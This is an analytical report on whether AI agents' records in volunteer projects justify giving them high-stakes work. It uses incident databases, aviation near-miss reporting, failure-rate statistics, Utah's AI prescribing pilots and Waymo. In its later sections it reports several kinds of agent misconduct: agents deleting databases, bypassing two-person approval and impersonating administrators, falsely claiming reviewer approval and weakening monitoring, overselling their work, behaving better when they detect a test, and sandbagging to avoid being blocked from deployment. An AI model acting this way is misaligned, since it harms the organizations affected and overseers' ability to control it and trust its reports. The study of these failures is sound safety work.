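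At least two records in the AI Incident Database clearly fit. Incident 1373 covers the attack on Shambaugh, and incident 1668 is listed on the database's *DSEWiki* page. That page describes the agents on the German wiki as "apparently linked to OpenAI," which is more cautious than Fortune's wording.

Two more incidents may have involved volunteers. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page links open-source maintainers to incident 1633, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during security tests by a UK government institute. It isn't clear whether those maintainers were unpaid. In incident 1424, Claude Code reportedly deleted the database and backup copies of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community, but the record doesn't show how much of the community's work volunteers do.

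This count is a minimum because it depends on how editors have labeled the harmed parties. It is also far too small to show whether agents are safer in volunteer settings than in companies. But in both clear cases, agents caused harm by misusing a public space, not by doing poor work on a task that volunteers had given them.

### Mistakes about who did what

A record can be wrong about whether an agent acted at all. In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared a post from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, that called for private spaces where humans couldn't watch the bots. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a person posing as a bot had written it. Posts that bots did write also depended on their owners' instructions, an arrangement that *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) describes as "more puppetry than autonomy."

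In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. Agents that run on OpenClaw typically wake every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A ratio below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and a ratio above 1 suggested that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

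This is the source of the estimate, raised in the MJ Rathbun case, that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Li's finding is narrower because it covers accounts rather than activity, and prompting an agent isn't the same as pretending to be one. Timing can also mislead. If an agent leaves nine four-hour gaps between posts and then a 48-hour gap because its computer was off, it scores about 1.6 and looks human-influenced.

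People also mistake agents for humans. Wang and colleagues describe a bot that answered questions on Reddit for about a week before an engineer identified it. Until then, readers took its comments for a person's. An agent's failure won't appear in the log if people never learn that an agent was involved. A log that credits an agent with a person's hoax makes agents look more independent than they are.

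Journalists can also add errors to a true story. On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about MJ Rathbun's attack that attributed quotes to Shambaugh's blog that weren't in it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the Ars Technica reporters, said he was ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the post instead of Shambaugh's words. According to Ars Technica's *Retraction* (2026), the article went up at 2:40 p.m. and came down at 4:22 p.m.

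AIID includes the retraction among its six reports on the incident, so careful readers can learn about the error. But *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (2026), a copy on another website, still contains quotes that don't appear in Shambaugh's post. The Agent Incident Registry requires a word-for-word quote in every record, but this rule wouldn't catch the error because the copy does contain those words. A curator would have to check the original post. The number of reports is also a poor guide to how well an incident is established, since Ars Technica and 404 Media both relied on Shambaugh's account.

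### How aviation collects near misses

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others since 1976. It invites reports of close calls and hazards as well as rule violations, according to its director, Hooey (2021). Close calls are useful because they happen much more often than accidents and because, as NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out, the crew survives and can describe what happened.

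Reporting to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and confidential. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and isn't allowed to tell the FAA who sent a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA won't fine someone or suspend their certificate over an accidental violation if they report it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

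Two analysts read each report within five working days, and NASA combines reports of the same event. An analyst may phone the person who sent a report before removing identifying details. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway in bad weather. People could see that a clearer marking would help without knowing how often pilots made that mistake.

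By the end of 2023, ASRS had received more than two million reports, yet the FAA warns against using them to measure trends. People choose whether to report, and NASA doesn't investigate most of what they say. For example, reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but that didn't mean each flight had become safer. The public database is even more selective. NASA enters fewer than 20% of reports in it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

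NASA tried to measure incident rates separately. From 2001 to 2004, it surveyed more than 29,000 pilots about how much they had flown and how many incidents they had seen, which in principle made it possible to calculate a rate. But the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that flaws in the survey's design made the results too unreliable to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). Asking people about uneventful work as well as failures may therefore not be enough to produce a usable failure rate.

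Designers of a similar system for AI agents would have to decide who reports, who receives the reports, whether near misses count and whether reporters can stay anonymous. Wei and Heim (2025) set out these choices, among others, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Aviation's incentives may not carry over. Pilots have a certificate to protect, so immunity gives them a reason to report, while an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's has little to gain by reporting. A pilot is also on the plane during a near miss, but an agent's operator may not be watching. Maintainers and wiki editors would often be better placed to report near misses, because they see agents' errors before they do damage. But each report would take more of these volunteers' unpaid time, which agents have already made scarce.

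## How much trouble-free work would justify high-stakes use?

Even if a charity logged every task its agent attempted and the agent never made a mistake, the log might not rule out a failure rate too high for dangerous work. Under ideal conditions, it takes about 30,000 flawless tasks to support the claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, and about three million to support the claim that it fails less than once in a million. In practice it takes more, because tasks resemble one another and operators keep changing their agents. Operators can reduce the number of tasks needed by limiting the damage a mistake can do.

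### What a clean record can show

Let p be the chance that an agent fails any one task. If the tasks are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another no more or less likely, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

An agent that fails one task in 50 has a 13% chance of getting through 100 tasks without a failure, so a clean record of that length wouldn't be surprising. An agent that fails one in 20 has less than a 1% chance. To find where to draw the line, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

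p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. When the number of tasks, n, is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n (the rule of three). The last column of the table assumes an agent that sends 50 shift reminders a week.

| Tasks with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 50 tasks a week |
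|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 weeks |
| 500 | 0.6% | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 11 and a half years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,150 years |

The bound is a plausible upper limit on the agent's failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 100 clean tasks, the true rate could be 2% or zero, and we can't tell which from the record. The record is still useful after a single failure, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so it would take about 47,000 tasks to support a rate of one in 10,000.

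The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how many tasks the agent does. At a hospital that gave an agent 1,000 tasks a day, one failure in 10,000 would mean a mistake every ten days on average. The acceptable rate also depends on who would otherwise do the work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery. Because surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable robot could make patients safer.

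### Utah's prescribing pilots

A pilot program in Utah shows how a regulator can loosen oversight as an AI system's record grows. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year trial of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to adults. The trial isn't in a volunteer-run organization, and the system is narrower than most agents, but it will eventually issue prescriptions without prior approval.

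According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company says two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician later reviews every case. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a clinician.

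If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. Even after a perfect first stage, the system could therefore make errors for nearly three patients in 100 when it begins prescribing on its own. After 500 cases without errors, the upper bound is about 0.6%.

To move to the program's next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 10%. A system with a true rate of 8% would have an 18% chance of meeting the agreement target over 100 cases. Not every disagreement is an error, though, since two good doctors may prefer different creams.

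The record is even weaker evidence of safety for small groups of patients. If only five of the first 100 patients had a particular skin type, five correct prescriptions would give an upper bound of 45% on the error rate for that group.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Ten thousand cases without an error would put an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate. But in real-world cases, the company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 test cases could have included up to 400 disagreements. The earlier testing is good evidence of how the system usually performs, but how much it shows about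 serious errors depends on how many of the disagreements involved one.

The formula leaves out two important protections, one of which is physician review. If the system made an error for 3% of patients and physicians caught nine-tenths of those errors before treatment began, 0.3% of patients would receive a wrong prescription. Review after treatment begins can't prevent the first wrong dose, but it can shorten the wrong treatment. Checking a monthly sample protects patients less. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a physician who checked 100 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the ten.

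Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the record, because an error that nobody notices counts as a success. If physicians caught only half of all errors, 100 apparently clean cases would put the upper limit on the true error rate at about 6%, not 3%. The same problem arises when a hurried open-source maintainer reviews an agent's work.

The other protection is the short list of drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, can't prescribe oral medication and doesn't treat severe acne. A wrong choice will usually mean irritated skin or a few weeks of a cream that doesn't work. The same 3% bound would be unacceptable for insulin. The short list also makes future cases more like the ones physicians have already checked.

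Utah's other prescribing pilot is riskier. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Doctronic's agent may renew 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review its decisions for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in the first 250, that would put an upper bound of 1.2% on the agent's error rate.

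The early results were imperfect and are hard to interpret. According to an account quoted by Human Progress, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations. That measure is lenient, because two physicians who decided independently and each agreed only 83% of the time would produce the same figure. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, which is a safer kind of mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review.

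### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini examined systems that had to be extremely reliable, such as aircraft controls, for which regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 planes would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

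The researchers asked how much confidence a long run without failures should give someone who starts with no opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 trouble-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only 0.1%. Testers would need to see a billion trouble-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to about 114 years. By the same reasoning, 30,000 flawless shift reminders would give roughly even odds that the next 30,000 will be flawless.

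A tester with good reasons to trust the software can start from a stronger belief and test for less time. Engineers often have such reasons for physical structures. If a bridge holds 50 tons, it will almost certainly hold 40. The same reasoning doesn't work for software, because an unusual combination of events can make it fail even after it has handled cases that looked harder. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who sees 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, and wants even odds of a million more, would essentially have to believe before testing that the software could run for a million hours without failing.

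Finding and fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns. In data from one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers find the common faults first, then wait longer for each of the rest. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time.

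Another approach is to test the parts of a system separately and combine the results. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and a second AI system that checks its work misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, a dangerous mistake gets through once in a million tasks, and about 3,000 trials of each without a failure could support that claim, instead of three million trials of the two together. But if the mistakes happen on unusually hard tasks and the checker misses half of them, one gets through every 2,000 tasks. To show that the two almost never fail together, testers would have to run about as many joint trials as separate testing was meant to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the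 versions had failed independently.

All these calculations also assume that the tests match the conditions of use. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. A clean record at a food bank may not include any conflicting orders from two doctors, sudden changes in a patient's condition or attackers who stand to gain from a mistake, and reweighting the record can't show how an agent would handle situations that are missing from it.

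Some software is very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by running a great many of them for years. It would be unacceptable to use the same method to find out whether an agent kills patients.

A better option is to build safeguards around the program so that it doesn't have to be nearly perfect. British nuclear guidelines at the time never let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A hospital could fit its pumps with a dose limit that the agent can't change. The agent would still need testing, but it wouldn't need a record of three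 million flawless decisions.

### When 10,000 tasks count as 196

So far, each task has counted as a separate piece of evidence. But tasks within one project often share instructions, code and reviewers, so if the first one goes well, the others probably will too. Statisticians can adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would be about as informative:

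n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of tasks, m is the number in each project, and ρ (rho) measures how similar results are within a project. It is 0 if results from the same project are no more alike than results from different projects, and 1 if every task in a project has the same result.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks in ten projects, with 1,000 in each, and ρ is only 0.05. The effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 50.95, or about 196. If the agent had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be roughly 1.5%, instead of the 0.03% it would be if the tasks were independent.

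More work in the same ten projects would hardly help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200, however many tasks the agent did. Spreading the original 10,000 tasks over 1,000 projects, with ten in each, would raise it to about 6,900. The number of different projects therefore matters much more than the number of tasks, and a charity that has used an agent for years may have less evidence to offer another organization than people would expect from its task count.

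The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption. Researchers can't calculate ρ from a clean record, because if every task in every project succeeded, the outcomes don't vary. They would have to estimate it from similar agents that sometimes failed. The formula also ignores dependence between projects. For example, ten charities whose agents use the same AI model could all have trouble with the same unusual request.

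Dependence can distort a count of failures too, as with the false claim about Heifer that AI Village's agents kept repeating.

### When the model or its permissions change

As the Tessa case showed, good results from one version of a system are weaker evidence about the next version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

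If an agent did 50 tasks a week and switched to a new model every three months, each model would do about 650 tasks. If each model were judged only on its own record, the upper bound on its failure rate could not fall below about 0.46%, even with no failures.

An agent's old record still counts as some evidence after its model is replaced. A new model from the same company will often do better on the tasks its predecessor handled well, and an operator can check this by rerunning past tasks before the switch. Those tests can reveal mistakes, but they are less useful for finding new habits, such as contacting people the old model would have left alone. A sensible operator would treat the old record as a reason to expect good results, but would supervise the new model closely until it had a record of its own.

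New permissions create a clearer gap in an agent's record. An agent that has drafted 30,000 emails for a person to send has no record of sending email itself, and has had no chance to send one to the wrong address. AWS's scheme, in which agents earn the right to modify things partly by reading and listing them well, has this weakness at every promotion. Supervising agents more closely after each promotion would help more than requiring a higher score beforehand.

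*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's contract with Nolla, requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Nolla therefore can't use its record on acne creams to start prescribing something else without the other parties' agreement. Volunteer projects rarely have this kind of control over a stranger's agent.

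### Rare mistakes with large losses

A failure rate counts every failure equally, so an agent that fails less often can still be more dangerous. For example, one payment agent might lose $5 on one task in 20, while another loses $10 million on one task in 10,000. The first fails 500 times as often, but its average loss is 25 cents a task, compared with $1,000 for the second.

A trial would probably make the second agent look better. Over 1,000 tasks, the first would make about 50 mistakes, while the second would have a 90% chance of making none, in which case its average loss in the trial would be zero. This matters for the proving-ground argument because volunteer projects can produce plenty of evidence about small, frequent mistakes but very little about rare, disastrous ones.

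Multiplying the upper bound on the rate of such disasters by the largest possible loss gives an upper limit on the average loss per task. Suppose a bank will accept an average loss of $1 a task. If one mistake could cost $10 million, the bank needs a bound of one in ten million, which takes about 30 million clean tasks. If a spending cap that the agent can't override keeps any loss below $1,000, the bank needs a bound of only one in 1,000, or about 3,000 clean tasks. Nolla's short drug list helps in the same way, although nobody can put a dollar value on every injury. A cap on each action helps less if the agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

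### Waymo's 270 million miles

Driverless cars have a large record of high-stakes work. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. This is much stronger evidence than a volunteer project could provide, because the cars were doing the actual job on public roads, and their known mileage makes it possible to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

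Waymo could show this without a perfect record because injury crashes are common enough among human drivers that a large difference becomes clear over hundreds of millions of miles. Measuring rarer events takes more driving. If the cars had covered all 270 million miles without a particular kind of accident, the upper bound on its rate would still be about one in 90 million miles, which is roughly how often human drivers in the US have fatal crashes.

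Even this record didn't cover every condition equally well. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

These incidents don't contradict the 82% figure, because cars can be much safer than people on average and still handle one situation badly. The total mileage doesn't show how often the cars came to a closed freeway, and a few hundred such encounters would be a small sample no matter how many ordinary miles the cars drove. California's restriction applied only to freeways, and a week later Waymo was still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

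## What changes when the stakes rise?

Waymo's cars were doing the job that people wanted to judge them on, and their record still had a gap for closed freeways. An agent that has worked only for volunteers, by contrast, would have different tasks, more access and different supervision at a hospital, bank or power network. Most of these differences make the volunteer record too favorable as a guide to high-stakes work. A few make it too harsh, mainly because volunteers often have fewer ways to catch an agent's mistakes than paid professionals do.

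### How the settings differ

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute says that the more access an agent has and the higher the stakes of its task, the more harm its mistakes can do. Other things change too. In the table, "too favorable" means that a hospital relying on the volunteer record would underestimate the harm.

| | Volunteer project | Hospital, bank or power network | The volunteer record is probably |
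|---|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Mostly drafts, reminders, documentation and small fixes | More doses, payments and switching orders | Too favorable |
| Permissions | Often only to propose a change | Often to act on live systems | Too favorable |
| Adversaries | Few, except in widely used software | Thieves, extortionists and hostile states | Too favorable |
| Reversibility | Usually high | Often low | Too favorable |
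| Time to detect errors | Minutes to years | Sometimes seconds, but harm can come first | Too favorable |
| Reviewers' training | Varies widely | Formal and specific to the job | Too harsh |
| Legal duty | Light, and hard to enforce against an anonymous operator | Heavy | Too harsh |

The mix of tasks in an agent's record matters because agents have done best on low-risk work such as documentation. But renewing a routine prescription may be easier for an agent than rewriting part of an unfamiliar program, so a poor record in open source wouldn't rule out every job in a hospital.

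Permissions and reversibility mostly affect how much harm each failure does. If an agent proposes a bad change to a maintainer, the maintainer rejects it. If the agent could make the same change directly to a live system, people would suffer the results, and in a hospital, reverting the change would not undo harm already done to a patient.

Adversaries can raise an agent's failure rate by repeating the requests it mishandles. Suppose an agent mishandles one kind of request in 10,000. A food bank's volunteers may never send that kind, but a thief who discovers it can send it repeatedly to a commercial bank's agent. Popular open-source projects are a partial exception among volunteer-run organizations, because attackers as patient as Jia Tan already target them.

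An agent looks better than it is when its errors take a long time to find. Grid operators can see within seconds that a line has lost power, whereas a false statement on an obscure wiki page can last for years. Volunteer records may lead us to underestimate how quickly a high-stakes organization would find an error. But quick detection is little help if a patient has already received an overdose.

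Trained reviewers should catch more errors than whichever volunteers are free, and an organization that can lose its license has a strong reason to restrict its agents and investigate their failures. But training may protect less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without proper scrutiny. The better a system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. Reviewers may check a hospital agent that has been right 999 times in a row less carefully than a Wikipedia bot that everybody distrusts.

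Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so a count of five verdicts against two doesn't settle the matter. Excellent reviewers could make up for a harder mix of tasks, and one determined attacker could outweigh all the other factors.

### Recalculating a failure rate

Researchers can correct for some of these differences if they know enough about both settings. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) calls this problem transportability and defines it as a license to transfer causal effects learned from experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. For example, researchers might ask whether an approval step that halves an agent's errors at a food bank would also halve them at a hospital.

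Their method begins with a selection diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and extra marks show where the two populations may differ. Researchers can use the diagram to work out, before seeing any data, whether a transfer is possible and, if so, which measurements they need from each population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives examples of models that rule out a transfer.

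The same reasoning applies to a failure rate. In the easiest case, the settings differ only in how often each type of task comes up, and reweighting works as it did for the charity's shift reminders and grant reports.

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of reversible tasks and 10% of irreversible ones. At a volunteer project, 95% of the tasks are reversible, but at a hospital only 40% are:

Volunteer project: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%

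Hospital: 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 10% = 6.8%

The agent is just as good at each type of task in both places, but its overall failure rate is nearly three times as high at the hospital. Failures that nobody could undo would increase twelvefold, from five in every 1,000 tasks at the volunteer project to 60 at the hospital.

Even here, the estimate for the hospital depends on a small part of the record. If the project logged 1,000 tasks, only 50 were irreversible, and the agent failed on five of those. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is about 3% to 22%, so the hospital's overall failure rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

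If the project had no irreversible tasks, its overall failure rate would be 2%, and the failure rate on irreversible tasks could be anything from 0% to 100%. The hospital's overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 60.8%. Logging another million reversible tasks would hardly narrow that range.

The calculation also fails if the failure rates change. If attackers targeted the hospital and the agent's failure rate on irreversible tasks rose from 10% to 25%, the overall rate would be 15.8% instead of 6.8%. If pharmacists caught most of the mistakes and cut the 10% to 3%, the overall rate would be 2.6%. In either case, the selection diagram would need a mark on failure itself as well as on the mix of tasks. The hospital would have to measure the size of the change, because the volunteer data can't show it.

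Rates of misbehavior can differ greatly even between fairly similar settings. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used AI judges to look for two kinds of misbehavior in sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce, the AI research organization that published the study. One was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission. The other was overselling, in which an agent made misleading or overconfident claims about what it had done. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

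Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions. At the SWE-chat rate, Transluce's staff would have had about 70 severe cases of evasion, but they had one at most. Transluce's staff may have used different models, set different tasks or given better instructions, and the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the difference. Still, both groups used agents to write software, so their work was much more similar than the work of a food bank and an intensive care unit.

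### Correcting mistakes afterward

Reversibility also determines which kinds of oversight can work. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a setting where a handful of decisions can't matter much. People can watch what an AI system does, retrain it on the results and put the improved version to work. When the job changes, the system may do badly until retraining helps it adapt, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm, so nobody has to predict every tricky case in advance. The argument requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take resources out of people's control.

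Christiano's goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people intend, within a limit proportional to:

ρk√T

Here ρ is the largest difference any one decision can make (unrelated to the ρ in the formula for effective sample size), k is the delay, in decisions, before people can retrain the system, and T is the total number of decisions.

Suppose one decision can cost at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit on total losses is $10,000 after 10,000 decisions, or $1 per decision, and $100,000 after a million decisions, or ten cents per decision, so the average falls as the system does more work. But if one decision can cost $10 million, the limit after a million decisions is $1 trillion, which is no protection. Christiano accepts this, saying the limit is meaningful only when ρk, the damage a system can do before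 retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

In volunteer settings, people often correct an agent's mistakes afterward, so the finished work can understate how many it made. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wiki edits, 20 of them are wrong, and editors repair 19. Readers of the finished articles would find only one error. A hospital considering the agent for work where the damage can't be repaired would need to know about all 20.

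An average over a long period can also hide a bad start. Suppose an agent does 50 tasks a week and gets ten wrong in its first week. Its operator then rewrites the instructions, and it makes no more mistakes all year. Its failure rate is below 0.4% for the year but was 20% for the first week. Ten mistakes may be acceptable while an operator learns how to instruct an agent if they are wrong shift reminders, but not if they are overdoses.

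Volunteer projects may not meet Christiano's conditions well. A charity usually can't retrain the model behind its agent, so it has to change the agent's instructions or permissions and hope that works. The conditions also require people to act promptly on what they find, and AI Village didn't do that with its agents' emails to strangers.

The best reply is that high-stakes organizations can often make individual decisions less dangerous. If a bank holds an agent's payments for a day before sending them, staff can cancel the bad ones, and experience of correcting agents on a wiki becomes more relevant. Hospital staff can likewise cancel a bad order if a nurse won't carry it out until the evening. Delay doesn't work in an emergency, or when a grid operator has seconds to respond. Christiano also warns that safeguards against sudden change may not be enough, because things could get worse through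 thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

Another good reply is that researchers can count mistakes that were later corrected, because Wikipedia and GitHub keep the faulty versions as well as the repaired ones. Researchers can then calculate the agent's original error rate and the share of errors that volunteers caught. This solves the problem of the 19 repaired edits, but it doesn't provide examples of irreversible tasks.

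One commenter on Christiano's post goes further and argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. Even if that is right, it would justify confidence only in agents' work in places like wikis, not in hospitals, where the first mistake could be disastrous.

### Do models act differently when they think they're in a test?

A failure rate is also a poor guide if an agent behaves differently when it appears to be in a test. There is now some direct evidence that a model can do this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the author put two of Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, an extra line at the start of the instructions described the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

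| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line also changes how much the newer model seems to have improved. Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than Fable 5.1 without the line and 87% less often with it. Someone who tested both models only under an obvious test label would greatly overestimate the progress. The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison comes from one unusual environment.

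Anthropic has found signs of the same thing inside a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal workings, and an AI judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of them, the judge found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so the 43% can't be used to correct a failure rate.

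Volunteer work is real, which helps avoid the problem of models recognizing a test. Zhang studied everyday coding sessions partly for this reason. But models sometimes think about being watched even in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports confirmed cases of models reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor them in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of the company's internal coding work and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are tiny, but they include only reasoning that the model wrote down.

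OpenAI points out that if a model behaves well only because it expects to be monitored, it will do so only where it has that expectation. Wikipedia and GitHub are public, so an agent there has good reason to expect that people can see its work. The same agent might expect less monitoring on a hospital's internal system, in which case its volunteer record would make it look more trustworthy than it is. It might just as easily expect closer monitoring at a hospital, and nobody has published a comparison of the two settings.

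There is less evidence on whether models respond to high stakes themselves. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told models that a high score would block their deployment. The released version of o3 took misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring badly, in 10.8% of samples, apparently partly because of the consequences of a high score. But those consequences affected the model, and it might respond differently to a danger to patients.

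A model can also be wrong about the stakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. We can't tell from these cases how the models would have behaved with accurate information. The cases do show that operators should make sure a test is isolated before telling an agent that it is.

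The most relevant outside judgment of a developer's own safety case comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), notes that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." The company's report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately and lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

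In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

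METR's reasoning also applies to volunteer records. An agent may have done no serious harm at a food bank because it had neither the ability nor the permissions to do any. That would be a good reason to let it keep working there, but not to give it access to drug pumps.

### A deleted database and a 13-hour outage

Two commercial failures from 2025 show how much permissions matter. In July, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had acted without permission. Wang and colleagues report that Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug, received an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

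Agents have done similar things in volunteer and community settings. Claude Code reportedly deleted DataTalks.Club's database and backups, and one of the agents behind the Manchester meetup ordered catering without approval. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents impersonated an administrator on the old German wiki. Some of the agents in Zhang's study merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it, which is similar to what Kiro did.

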